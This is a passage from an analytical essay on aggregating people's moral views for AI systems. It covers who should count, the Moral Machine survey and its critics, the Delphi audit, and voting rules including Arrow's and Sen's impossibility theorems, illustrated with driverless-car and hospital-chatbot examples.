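The choice of principle matters because including or excluding a group can change what the machine does. Children are one of several hard cases Seth Baum considers. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people. Leaving children out would hardly affect a car, but it could make a chatbot, or a security robot that enforces proper behaviour in public, less tolerant.

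People with cruel preferences could teach a car to drive dangerously. Excluding them might make the car safer, and some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals. But somebody has to decide who is too cruel to count. Seth Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness as a reminder that ideas about who is unfit have changed greatly. A designer could instead include everyone and discard only the cruel answers, but would then need a standard for judging answers.

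If only living people's views count, a car will probably drive faster and pollute more by default than if their descendants' views count too, because people tend to care less about the future than about the present. The same choice could determine whether a superintelligence spends resources on the present generation or saves them for later ones. The Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, so the people excluded could vastly outnumber the voters.

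Counting the views of animals could change the outcome even more. Robots already manage livestock in some places. A robot that learns its values only from people may treat the animals as factory farms do now, or worse if it learns from managers rather than more sympathetic farmhands. One that also learned from the animals might find ways to spare them suffering without producing less food. If it could not, it might accept lower production or, in the extreme case, set the animals free.

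Counting the views of AI systems is difficult because the systems can be copied. If a town of 20,000 adults voted on the driving default and also gave a vote to any AI system capable of moral reasoning, a company could win by running 20,001 copies of one system. Seth Baum finds both excluding and including the copies troubling. Excluding them just because they would win resembles apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority, but including them could give them control of the result.

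Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by taking part several times under different accounts. The town could apply this safeguard only after deciding whether the copies are 20,001 voters or one voter with 20,001 accounts. Beckman and Rosenberg, in Bowman's volume, argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes AI systems merely for being AI. To qualify, the systems would have to meet standards of both agency and patiency, roughly the capacity to be wronged or harmed, and it is uncertain whether they ever will.

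### Proxies

Animals cannot answer questionnaires and future people do not exist yet, so someone must speak for them if they are to have standing. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might do this for small children and animals. Arrhenius, in Bowman's volume, proposes "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people.

Appointing a proxy raises the question of standing again. A farmers' association and an animal welfare charity might both offer to represent the cows, and would probably vote differently. The designer also has to decide how many votes the proxy gets, because deciding to include a group doesn't settle this. A guardian angel for future people would almost never affect the result of a national poll if it had one vote, but would outvote everybody alive if it had one for each future person.

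### Who actually gets asked

Recruitment often determines whose views count before anyone has discussed the question. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Conitzer and colleagues report that researchers had found these people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, through the freelance site Upwork, through firms such as Scale AI and Lionbridge, and on purpose-built websites. The studies they cite date from 2018 to 2022, so they are poor evidence about today's workforce, but they do show how the selection works. Someone who never signs up for such a site, or will not work for the pay on offer, has no say in which answers the model learns to prefer.

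Conitzer and colleagues list unrepresentative data among the known problems with this kind of training. They suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. Either would probably be better than hiring whoever is available. But a sample represents only a particular population, and only in some respects. One that matches a country's mix of ages and regions may still miss its religious minorities and will miss foreigners.

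Public consultations have similar gaps. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?* points out that only the city's residents could vote in the Stockholm referendum on a congestion charge, although many people just outside the city were perhaps the most affected. Data cleaning can also exclude people. In the imaginary parliament based on the Moral Machine survey, anyone who had not finished the survey had no delegates.

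Those left out may be the people with most at stake. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing, in which software trained on past arrests guides the police, and the communities it affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it. LaCroix does not measure how common this is, but there is reason to expect it elsewhere, because a company can reach its customers and contractors much more cheaply than everyone its product affects.

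Even among those who take part, some people's views may count far more than others'. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the users who talked to it, and some of them quickly taught it to be obscene. Seth Baum describes the rule as "vote early and often". Many people did not want Tay to talk that way, but a vocal minority kept engaging with it and so did most of the training. Baum sees no sign that anyone designed Tay with a theory of ethics in mind, but its designers still gave some people more influence than others.

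Suppose ten users each send a chatbot 500 abusive messages, and a thousand others each send two polite ones. The ten supply 71% of what it learns from if every message counts equally, but only 1% if every person does. Seth Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better for Tay. It probably would have, but it would still have counted only people who chose to talk to a chatbot.

### Is one adult, one vote neutral?

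A designer might respond to all these difficulties by giving one equal vote to every competent adult. This familiar rule spares the designer from rating anyone's wisdom or virtue, but the designer must still decide which place or population to include and how to test competence. Most countries use age as the test, and Arrhenius asks whether the same age limit suits every kind of decision. The rule also gives no weight to children, animals and future people, with the effects on cars and farm robots already described.

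Familiarity is weak evidence of neutrality, because the people who find an electorate natural are usually the ones in it. Before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, expected that middle-class people who gained the vote would help the poor to gain it too. Instead, many of them wanted to preserve the institutions they had been attacking. Goodin suspects that people who resist letting foreigners vote are similarly protecting their privilege. Equal votes may still be widely accepted as fair, which is a good reason to use them, but choosing them for that reason is a moral judgement.

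There are also serious arguments for unequal votes, one of which concerns expertise. Suppose a doctor has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether a chatbot's medical answer is true, and two other evaluators each have a 60% chance. If they judge independently, a majority of the three will be right 79% of the time, so the company would do better to ask the doctor alone. Arrhenius observes that for someone who values democracy because it finds right answers, the natural test for including people is their competence rather than whether the decision affects them. Like the wise-crowd justification, this argument depends on there being a right answer, so it is much stronger for a drug dose than for whether the chatbot should tell a frightened patient the odds of survival.

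Conitzer and colleagues question anonymity, the condition in List and Pettit's theorem that rules out giving some people's votes more weight. They suggest that a developer might want to give more weight to evaluators who have more experience or higher ratings, and less to evaluators who have been influenced by their colleagues and therefore add less independent information. They leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI feedback. If evaluators earn high ratings by agreeing with the company's own staff, weighting votes by those ratings indirectly gives the staff's views extra influence.

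The other argument is that some people have more at stake. Suppose setting cars to drive fast by default benefits each of 100 passengers by 1 unit and harms each of 20 roadside residents by 10 units. With equal votes, the fast setting wins 100 to 20. If votes are proportional to stakes, as the all-affected principle suggests, the slow setting wins 200 to 100. Equal votes would fit the principle only if everyone had the same amount at stake.

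Weighting by stakes has an odd consequence, however. Let uᵢ(fast) and uᵢ(slow) be how well person i fares under each setting. If each person's vote has a weight equal to the difference between the two, and everyone votes for the setting that is better for them, then the fast setting's margin of victory is

Σ [uᵢ(fast) − uᵢ(slow)]

The fast setting therefore wins exactly when it produces more total benefit. If benefit means wellbeing, the poll gives the same answer as a utilitarian calculation. Arrhenius reaches a related result for future people: if guardian angels vote for them, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. An engineer who weighted votes this way would end up with a car that a utilitarian could have programmed without asking anyone, provided the utilitarian knew what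 was at stake for each person.

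## How are people's moral views found out, and who writes the options?

After deciding whose views should set a car's default driving style, an engineer still has to find out what those views are. Seth Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will go fast, but one that learns from a questionnaire about how she ought to drive will save energy. Both methods are technically easy, and each arguably captures her true view. She may think that only other people should slow down, or, like many people, she may disapprove of her own behaviour.

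Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. If everyone had a single consistent set of views, the two would agree, and measuring them would mostly mean collecting enough detail. Seth Baum cites a review by Frederick and colleagues of 41 studies of how people value the future as evidence that people have no such set. The studies used observed behaviour or surveys to estimate a yearly discount rate r, at which a harm t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of the same harm today. The estimates ran from −6% to infinity. Harm from exhaust fumes 50 years from now counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today at a rate of −6%, and counts for nothing at an infinite rate.

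Some of this spread reflects the different goods studied, such as money and health, but Seth Baum attributes much of it to the methods of measurement. Hardly any designer would program a car with either extreme, so the full range exaggerates the practical problem. But over 50 years, the difference between 1% and 5% changes the weight of a harm sevenfold, and a designer could defend either figure.

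The designer could pick the method that gives the better result, much as some states make organ donation the default because they think more people should donate. But the designer would then have to decide whether cars should save time or energy, which consulting people was meant to avoid. Letting each person choose between being observed and being asked doesn't help much either, because that choice needs a default too.

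### Idealised preferences

Another option is to estimate what people would think after careful reflection. Seth Baum quotes Muehlhauser and Helm's hope that this "may dissolve the contradictions within each person's current preferences". Coherent extrapolated volition is the most ambitious version, but in any version the designer must decide how the imagined reflection proceeds.

One decision is whether people reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky wanted them to reflect together, because he thought being around others makes people nicer. Seth Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that people working mostly alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

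The designer also has to decide how long the reflection lasts. The philosopher David Benatar concluded by reasoning that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out after the present generation. He presumably did not start out wanting that, so a machine that consulted an idealised Benatar would get very different instructions depending on when it ended the reflection. Seth Baum thinks that reflection made Benatar's views worse. A defender of idealisation could reply that Benatar has not reflected for long enough, but if "long enough" means "until the answer looks right", the designer is supplying the answer.

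Idealised preferences are also harder to check than ordinary ones. If the fast driver complains that her car is too slow, a designer who used a questionnaire can show her the form she filled in. A designer who used idealised preferences can only tell her that she would agree if she thought about it more. She may well find that more presumptuous than if an engineer had openly picked a speed.

### The Moral Machine

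Most designers who want public views will settle for asking people, and somebody has to write the questions. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website whose data Kuilman and colleagues used for their imaginary parliament. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Moral Machine experiment* as a "serious game". Visitors saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors answered "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions in ten languages.

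Each group had one to five members drawn from 20 characters, which included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 focused on the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That made nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

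The researchers then estimated how much each factor mattered. For age, they took the probability that people spared young characters, averaged over all the other factors, and subtracted the probability that they spared old ones. The difference was 0.49, which means that people choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also showed weaker but clear preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

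The preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues found that the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a Southern cluster of mostly Latin American countries. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality also distinguished more between characters of high and low status.

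The respondents were people who chose to visit the website. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave demographic details, only 27% were women, and most users were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American respondents to match the country's population in sex, age, income and education, the direction and order of almost all the effects stayed the same. This suggests that imbalances in those four traits had little effect on the overall pattern, but the reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out the site and those who don't. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

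Even a representative sample would have had only the same two options, with no way to answer "I don't know" or to say that the car should ignore people's sex. The website also told visitors with certainty who everyone was and who would die, which a real car could not know. The researchers called this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

These limits matter because Awad and colleagues compared their results with official policy. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that driverless cars should make no distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues thought this clashed with the strong public preference for sparing children, and predicted a "strong backlash" when a car sacrificed children in such a dilemma.

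### A third option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that people had appeared to favour unequal treatment because they were given only two options. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. They randomly assigned about half to a simplified version of the Moral Machine's choices, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

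Of the respondents who had to choose, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so both figures describe roughly the same population, and at least 85% of it would apparently give both answers if asked both questions. The two answers are consistent, because a person can think that sex shouldn't affect what a car does and still pick the women if forced to pick someone. But a manufacturer that used the forced answer as its policy would build a car that nearly all respondents reject.

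Bigman and Gray ran two more studies. In one, with 843 Americans, they reworded the third option to mention killing, and found that most people still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In the other, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it would have to swerve, to one that also considers who the people are.

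They also imagined a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but few would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's creators agreed that the method of measuring preferences can affect the results. But they pointed out that respondents who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when choosing between crashes. If millions had done so, the average preference would have been zero. They also objected that the new third option left out the word "kill", which appeared in the first two. One could describe the same policy as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. When Bigman and Gray used a more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage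 points on half of the questions.

The reply included previously unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, users who agreed to explain their decisions saw a slider for each of the nine factors, and could set it to the middle to show that the factor should not matter. The final slider positions of 585,531 users matched the forced choices on most factors but not on social status.

| | Forced choice | Choice with an equal option | Sliders |
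|---|---|---|---|
| More lives or fewer | strongly for more | equality not the most common answer | strongly for more |
| Young or old | strongly for the young | about 80% for equality | strongly for the young |
| Women or men | for women | 97.9% for equality | equality most common |
| High or low status | for high status | equality most common | equality most common |

The sliders are also an imperfect test. Each one started near the position the software had inferred from the user's earlier choices, which may have kept answers close to those choices. Bigman and Gray's friendly wording may have pushed people the other way.

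Comparing the methods can still help a designer. Results from all three suggest that people want cars to save more lives, so on that question it hardly matters which method the designer uses. On sex and status, the results of the two methods that let people choose equal treatment agree. Age is harder because the results of those two methods conflict, and another poll could not show which to believe. A regulator who relied on the sliders would expect anger if cars ignored age, while one who relied on the survey would expect anger if cars took age into account.

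Respondents who chose an added "equal" option may also have meant different things by it. Paulo and Bigman later argued that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, and proposed the concept of impartiality instead. For example, a car could treat a child and a pensioner equally by tossing a coin, or by never detecting their ages and staying in its lane. The coin gives each of them the same chance of survival, but staying in lane kills whoever is standing there.

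### Would people give the same answer again?

Awad and colleagues suggested that people's preferences on these matters may still be fragmented and inconsistent. If so, the forced choices and the direct questions may each measure a different part of them. One way to test this is to ask people the same question twice, but the Moral Machine had 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user was extremely unlikely to see the same one again.

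The researchers checked that the overall results did not depend on the order of the dilemmas. But overall results can stay the same even when individuals change their answers. If 1,000 people split 700 to 300, and 100 on each side later switch sides, the totals do not change, although a fifth of the respondents have given a different answer. This may not matter to a regulator who wants to know the national mood, but it matters more to a designer who justifies a system by saying that it respects each person's view.

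More than 99% of the users who saw the sliders moved at least one of them. This suggests that the preferences the software inferred from their choices rarely matched the ones they reported, though the figure includes small adjustments, and 13 dilemmas provide little data for inferring nine preferences. People's answers can also depend on the medium. In an experiment by Francis and colleagues, people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read about them than when they acted them out in virtual reality. One could argue that reading gives people more time to think, or that virtual reality makes them take the deaths more seriously. Which medium to choose depends on which state of mind one thinks should count.

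Forced choices also hide indecision. If someone clicks at random because both outcomes seem equally terrible, their answer looks the same as one given with firm conviction.

### Is a popular answer a right answer?

Some critics would object even to a perfect survey. John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), reconstructs the project's argument in four steps. First, the researchers find out what the public prefers. Second, they use this to claim popular acceptance and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that public agreement gives moral licence for those preferences. Fourth, they presume that this licence permits manufacturers to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them. Harris argues that the project fails at every step. The step from agreement to licence matters most for what designers may leave to the public. Even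 if nearly everyone agreed that a car should run over one pedestrian rather than another, the one run over might still have a complaint.

In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Hubert Etienne calls this way of collecting answers deeply incompatible with a moral investigation. According to Rigley's 2022 summary, also titled *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, he thinks the respondents were reacting rather than reasoning, and that adding up uninformed beliefs "does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He also objects that the website invited people to decide by morally irrelevant criteria, such as sex and social status. Rigley is persuaded by his distinction between describing people's morals and prescribing what to do, but less persuaded by his opposition to driverless cars as such.

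The project's creators answer that they never meant the survey to set policy. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they deny that what is popular is always right, and compare their work to opinion polls and public comment periods. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues likewise present the platform as a way to get a picture of human opinion. Their original paper argues that such a picture is useful in practice because citizens who reject the ethics built into driverless cars may refuse to use the cars, which would make the ethicists' work useless.

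This is a fair defence, and the 2018 paper supports most of it. The paper says that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". But it ends with the hope of machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", so the ambition Harris attacks does appear in the paper. Some of the project's creators had also helped to use the website's data to build a voting system that could decide such dilemmas automatically.

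If the survey is only meant to inform, its makers must describe the public's views accurately but need not show that those views are right. Bigman and Gray's results cast doubt on the survey's accuracy. Whoever receives the information also still has to make a moral judgement. A minister who reads that people would spare executives before homeless people has to decide whether to act on that preference, and Awad and colleagues clearly expect ministers not to.

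More recent work addresses how much weight such findings should get. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, returns to an approach that feeds data on public attitudes into a deliberation aimed at coherence between those attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. Its defenders would give public attitudes a larger role where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree. This seems more sensible than obeying or ignoring the survey, but it requires someone to judge which disagreements are reasonable.

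### Delphi

The Moral Machine's creators chose its nine factors deliberately and published them, but when a machine learns morals from text, its designers may make similar choices without noticing. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that gave a moral verdict on almost any situation a user typed in. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong.

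Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, audited the project. Delphi learned from pairs of a short description s and a judgement j that a person had written or selected. Training of this kind normally minimises

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

which means adjusting the model until it assigns the highest possible probability to the judgements people actually gave. At best, such a model gives the answers one would have got by polling the same people at the same time. The people were workers on Mechanical Turk, and where the datasets recorded who they were, they were overwhelmingly white and American. The situations came partly or wholly from the website Reddit, and three of the five datasets drew heavily on a forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

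Some of the labels were not moral judgements. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "It's bad", though it is unwise but hardly unethical. It applied "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you are Mormon, which is a religious rule, and to drinking coffee if you are pregnant, which is medical advice. It labelled cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag "indefensible", which many people would consider a political opinion. By grouping all of these with moral judgements, the designers took a position on what morality includes, probably without intending to.

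The wording of questions had similar effects. Whether you should do your homework may depend on what you want, your goals or the rules, and only the rules are plausibly a moral matter. The descriptions also left out most of the context. Annotators given a phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" had to imagine who was stealing and from whom, and they may have imagined different things.

Talat and colleagues think the main mistake was how Jiang and colleagues defined Delphi's task. Delphi gave verdicts such as "It's wrong", which tell people what to do, although Jiang and colleagues said it only described people's morals. Its designers trained it as if the typical answer were correct, but in parts of Europe the typical view of Roma people is hostile. They also counted the diversity of their annotators' judgements as a strength. That makes sense in a description of what people think,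 but a single set of verdicts contradicts itself if it includes conflicting judgements.

Talat and colleagues go further and say that providing ethical judgements is normative whatever the context. This seems too strong. If Delphi had answered "72% of our American annotators called this wrong", it would have been reporting a poll, which users could have disregarded. That change would have taken the designers little effort and made its answers more honest. But a robot that has to act cannot just report a percentage, so its designers would still have needed a rule for turning percentages into actions.

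Delphi's demonstration site carried a warning not to use its outputs as advice for humans. Since then, developers have mostly shaped the values of general-purpose chatbots by having people compare answers. This means developers don't have to compile a list of situations and verdicts, but somebody still decides which answers people compare and what counts as a better one.

### Before the ballot

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, trace such decisions to how designers formulate the problem. Their example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to search a set of arrest photographs for members of Congress. Of the members it falsely matched, 40% were people of colour, and the ACLU concluded that the police could not safely use the system. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence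 threshold than the company recommends for such uses.

Dobbe and colleagues think Amazon and the ACLU both valued protection but disagreed about what it meant. To Amazon it meant a system that worked as agreed with its customers, and to the ACLU it meant protecting anyone a camera might misidentify. A poll on whether Rekognition is safe could not have settled this, because whoever wrote it would have had to choose a threshold and decide whose safety counted. Some people also object to being included at all. When Waymo tested driverless cars in Phoenix, residents complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

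Visitors to the Moral Machine could not register that complaint, or say that the car should have been going more slowly or that the manufacturer should have fitted better brakes. *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* argues that the project asks the wrong questions and frames them so that respondents will fail to make good decisions. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects more generally that using trolley-style dilemmas to test machines misunderstands what the dilemmas are for. Philosophers usually strip a case down to see whether one feature affects our judgement, so the case doesn't need to resemble real traffic. Talat and colleagues add that seat belts save lives without any understanding of ethics. An engineer who takes this seriously might spend less time on whom a car should hit and more on its default speed, which affects how often a collision is unavoidable.

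Awad and colleagues answer part of this by saying that people need to agree beforehand on how cars should handle such crashes, however rare they are. That is a good reason to ask about crashes, but it doesn't justify asking only about them.

Designers can also let the public help write the options. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped teach an image generator what inclusive public spaces look like. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. In tests, evaluators favoured the retrained model more often than the original.

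This improves on nine factors chosen in a laboratory. However, the training method required a winner for each pair, so the researchers used majority voting to turn judgements on several criteria into a single preference. Many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the two images were equally good, that the images did not show enough, or that the answer depended on who was using the square and when. Mushkani argues that researchers should not force such answers into a choice between two images.

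Mushkani uses the term "ontological flattening" for the general problem of designers turning something people understand in different ways, such as safety or belonging, into a fixed category and then treating that category as neutral. Even a survey that measures "safety" very consistently could impose one group's idea of it, for example by counting street lights when some residents feel less safe where the police can see them.

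Machines cannot work without some simplification, and Mushkani accepts it if designers limit the system's scope, explain their categories, keep a record of dissent and let the people affected appeal. These conditions are demanding but workable. Someone must still choose the categories, but a resident who thinks the street lights were the wrong thing to count can find out who decided to count them and ask for a change.

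## Which rule should combine the answers, and does the choice matter?

Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to respond well when a frightened patient asks about the odds of survival. It has chosen 23 people to consult, and each has ranked three replies. Reply A gives the figure, reply B refers the patient to a doctor, and reply C asks whether the patient wants to hear a number. The hospital still needs an aggregation rule to turn the 23 rankings into one policy.

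The rankings come from an example by Conitzer and colleagues, who left the three options abstract:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules pick three different replies.

Under the Borda count, C gets two points for each of its 6 first places and one for each of its 13 second places, which makes 25. B has 24 points and A has 20, so the chatbot asks whether the patient wants to know.

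Instant runoff removes the reply with the fewest first-place votes and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. C has the fewest, with 6, so it is removed first. Four of its ballots go to A and two go to B, so A beats B by 12 to 11 and the chatbot gives the figure.

Ranked pairs compares the replies two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a circle, so the rule discards the one with the narrowest margin, A over B. That leaves B above C and C above A, so B wins and the chatbot refers the patient to a doctor.

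Each result has a reasonable defence. C may suit a hospital that wants to upset as few people as possible, because only four people rank it last, against eight for B and eleven for A. The case for A is that A and B have the most first places, and more people prefer A to B. The case for B is that whichever reply wins, a majority would have preferred a particular other one, and that majority is smallest if B wins (12 people, against 13 for C and 15 for A).

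The example shows that the rules can disagree, but not how often they do. With only two options, all three rules amount to a majority vote. They would also agree if nearly everybody ranked the same reply first.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how a group's majority preferences can be circular even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Three voters are enough, if they rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

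In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. In his framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains in detail, a rule is a function f that turns people's rankings into a collective preference. Arrow set five conditions, and behind each is an idea about how a group ought to decide:

- Unrestricted domain: f gives a result for every possible combination of rankings. Nobody's opinions are out of bounds before the vote.
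- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle. The group should be as coherent as a rational person.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, then f ranks x above y. When people all agree, nobody should overrule them.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences f follows whatever everyone else thinks. This is a very weak form of political equality.
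- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how f ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. What people think of z should not settle a dispute between x and y.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. He called the conditions "value judgments", and people have disputed most of them.

James Buchanan, for example, objected that Arrow had no reason to expect a group to be coherent in the way a person is. Arrow later gave a different reason for the social ordering condition: without it, the result can depend on the order in which the options are compared. If the hospital uses majority votes, whoever sets that order can choose the chatbot's reply. If the hospital starts with A against B, A wins but then loses to C, so the chatbot asks. If it starts with B against C, B wins but then loses to A, so the chatbot gives the figure.

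Independence is the most controversial condition, and all three rules above violate it. Suppose two of the nine BCA voters change their ballots to BAC. No voter has changed their mind about B and C, but C loses two Borda points and falls to 23, so B now wins with 24. This looks arbitrary if one thinks that only views about B and C should decide between them. But where voters rank A may be useful information. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would require the collective ranking of Gore and Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, another candidate.

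The two voters might also be lying, because they want B to win and can make that happen by pretending to like C less than A. When critics raised this problem with Borda, he reportedly answered that his scheme was for honest people. Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule, not just Borda's, sometimes rewards dishonest ballots.

Non-dictatorship has attracted the least criticism, perhaps because it requires so little. Mishra (2023) observes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that a rule that gave all the power to two people could satisfy it without being democratic.

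Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets people train an AI system while respecting democratic norms. This is right if it means that no rule has every property one might want. But many rules treat all voters equally, and the theorem doesn't imply that they are all equally bad. Mishra's advice that developers publish their rules is still sound. Two developers could collect the same opinions but build models that behave differently because they combined the opinions differently, and outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened without knowing the rules.

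### Ways out of the theorem

A designer could try to escape Arrow's result by weakening the demand for a coherent ranking, so that the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, this leaves only oligarchies, which few designers would consider an improvement. In an oligarchy, some set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each of them can block any collective preference that goes against their own.

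Restricting the domain is more promising where people's opinions have a suitable structure. Suppose a car has a fast, a medium and a slow setting, and everyone likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a circle, and the median voter's favourite wins. The engineer who polls a town about driving speeds can therefore satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. The hospital probably cannot, because its three replies have no obvious order.

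The engineer still has to choose a rule. Suppose three people rank the settings fast, medium, slow, and two rank them medium, slow, fast. These preferences are single-peaked, and fast beats each of the other settings by 3 votes to 2. But the Borda count gives medium 7 points and fast 6, so medium wins. The engineer has to decide whether three people who want to go fast should prevail over two who like that setting least.

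Most voting theorists give up independence. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the work since Arrow is that a ranking-based rule must give it up to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Many rules remain, including the three that disagree about the chatbot.

All of these options assume that people supply only rankings. A ranking shows that a passenger prefers the slow setting, but not how much. Arrow left this information out on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later proved that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people.

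Suppose Ana and Ben rate two settings from 0 to 10. Ana gives fast 10 and slow 0, while Ben gives fast 5 and slow 8. If the engineer adds up the ratings, fast wins by 15 to 8. But Ben may never use the ends of a scale. If the engineer stretches his ratings to run from 0 to 10, the settings tie at 10 each. The engineer can't tell from the ratings whether Ben cares less than Ana or only expresses himself more mildly. Stretching the ratings gives each person's strongest preference the same weight, which is one view of equality, while leaving them alone gives more weight to people who report stronger feelings.

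*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) is more hopeful, suggesting that the problem of comparing people's preferences may not apply to AI systems. A machine that knew Ana and Ben well might estimate their feelings better than a questionnaire can, but it would still need a common scale on which to compare them. Such comparisons can then be used in several ways. A utilitarian would add up everyone's wellbeing, while a follower of John Rawls's difference principle would give priority to the worst off. The paper also discusses impossibility theorems about populations of different sizes.

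Grades are a compromise between rankings and measured feelings. If people call each reply good, acceptable or terrible, the hospital can choose the reply with the highest median grade. Median grading satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions, and Arrow came to see its potential late in life. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "acceptable" is another's "terrible", an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

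### Private matters

So far the aim has been to find one answer for everybody, but some questions may not be for the group to decide. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) starts from the objection that majority decision is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your own home, it should not matter that most of your neighbours would prefer white.

Sen turned this thought into a condition called minimal liberalism. At least two people must each have some pair of options between which their own preference is decisive. In Mishra's notation, Dᵢ is the set of pairs reserved for person i, and C(P) is the set of options the rule chooses when people's preferences are P:

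if (x, y) is in Dᵢ and i prefers x to y, then y is not in C(P)

No rule can satisfy this condition together with unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition. The result holds even without independence or a complete collective ranking, so giving up those requirements does not avoid it.

Sen's example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Econlib gives their preferences:

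| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

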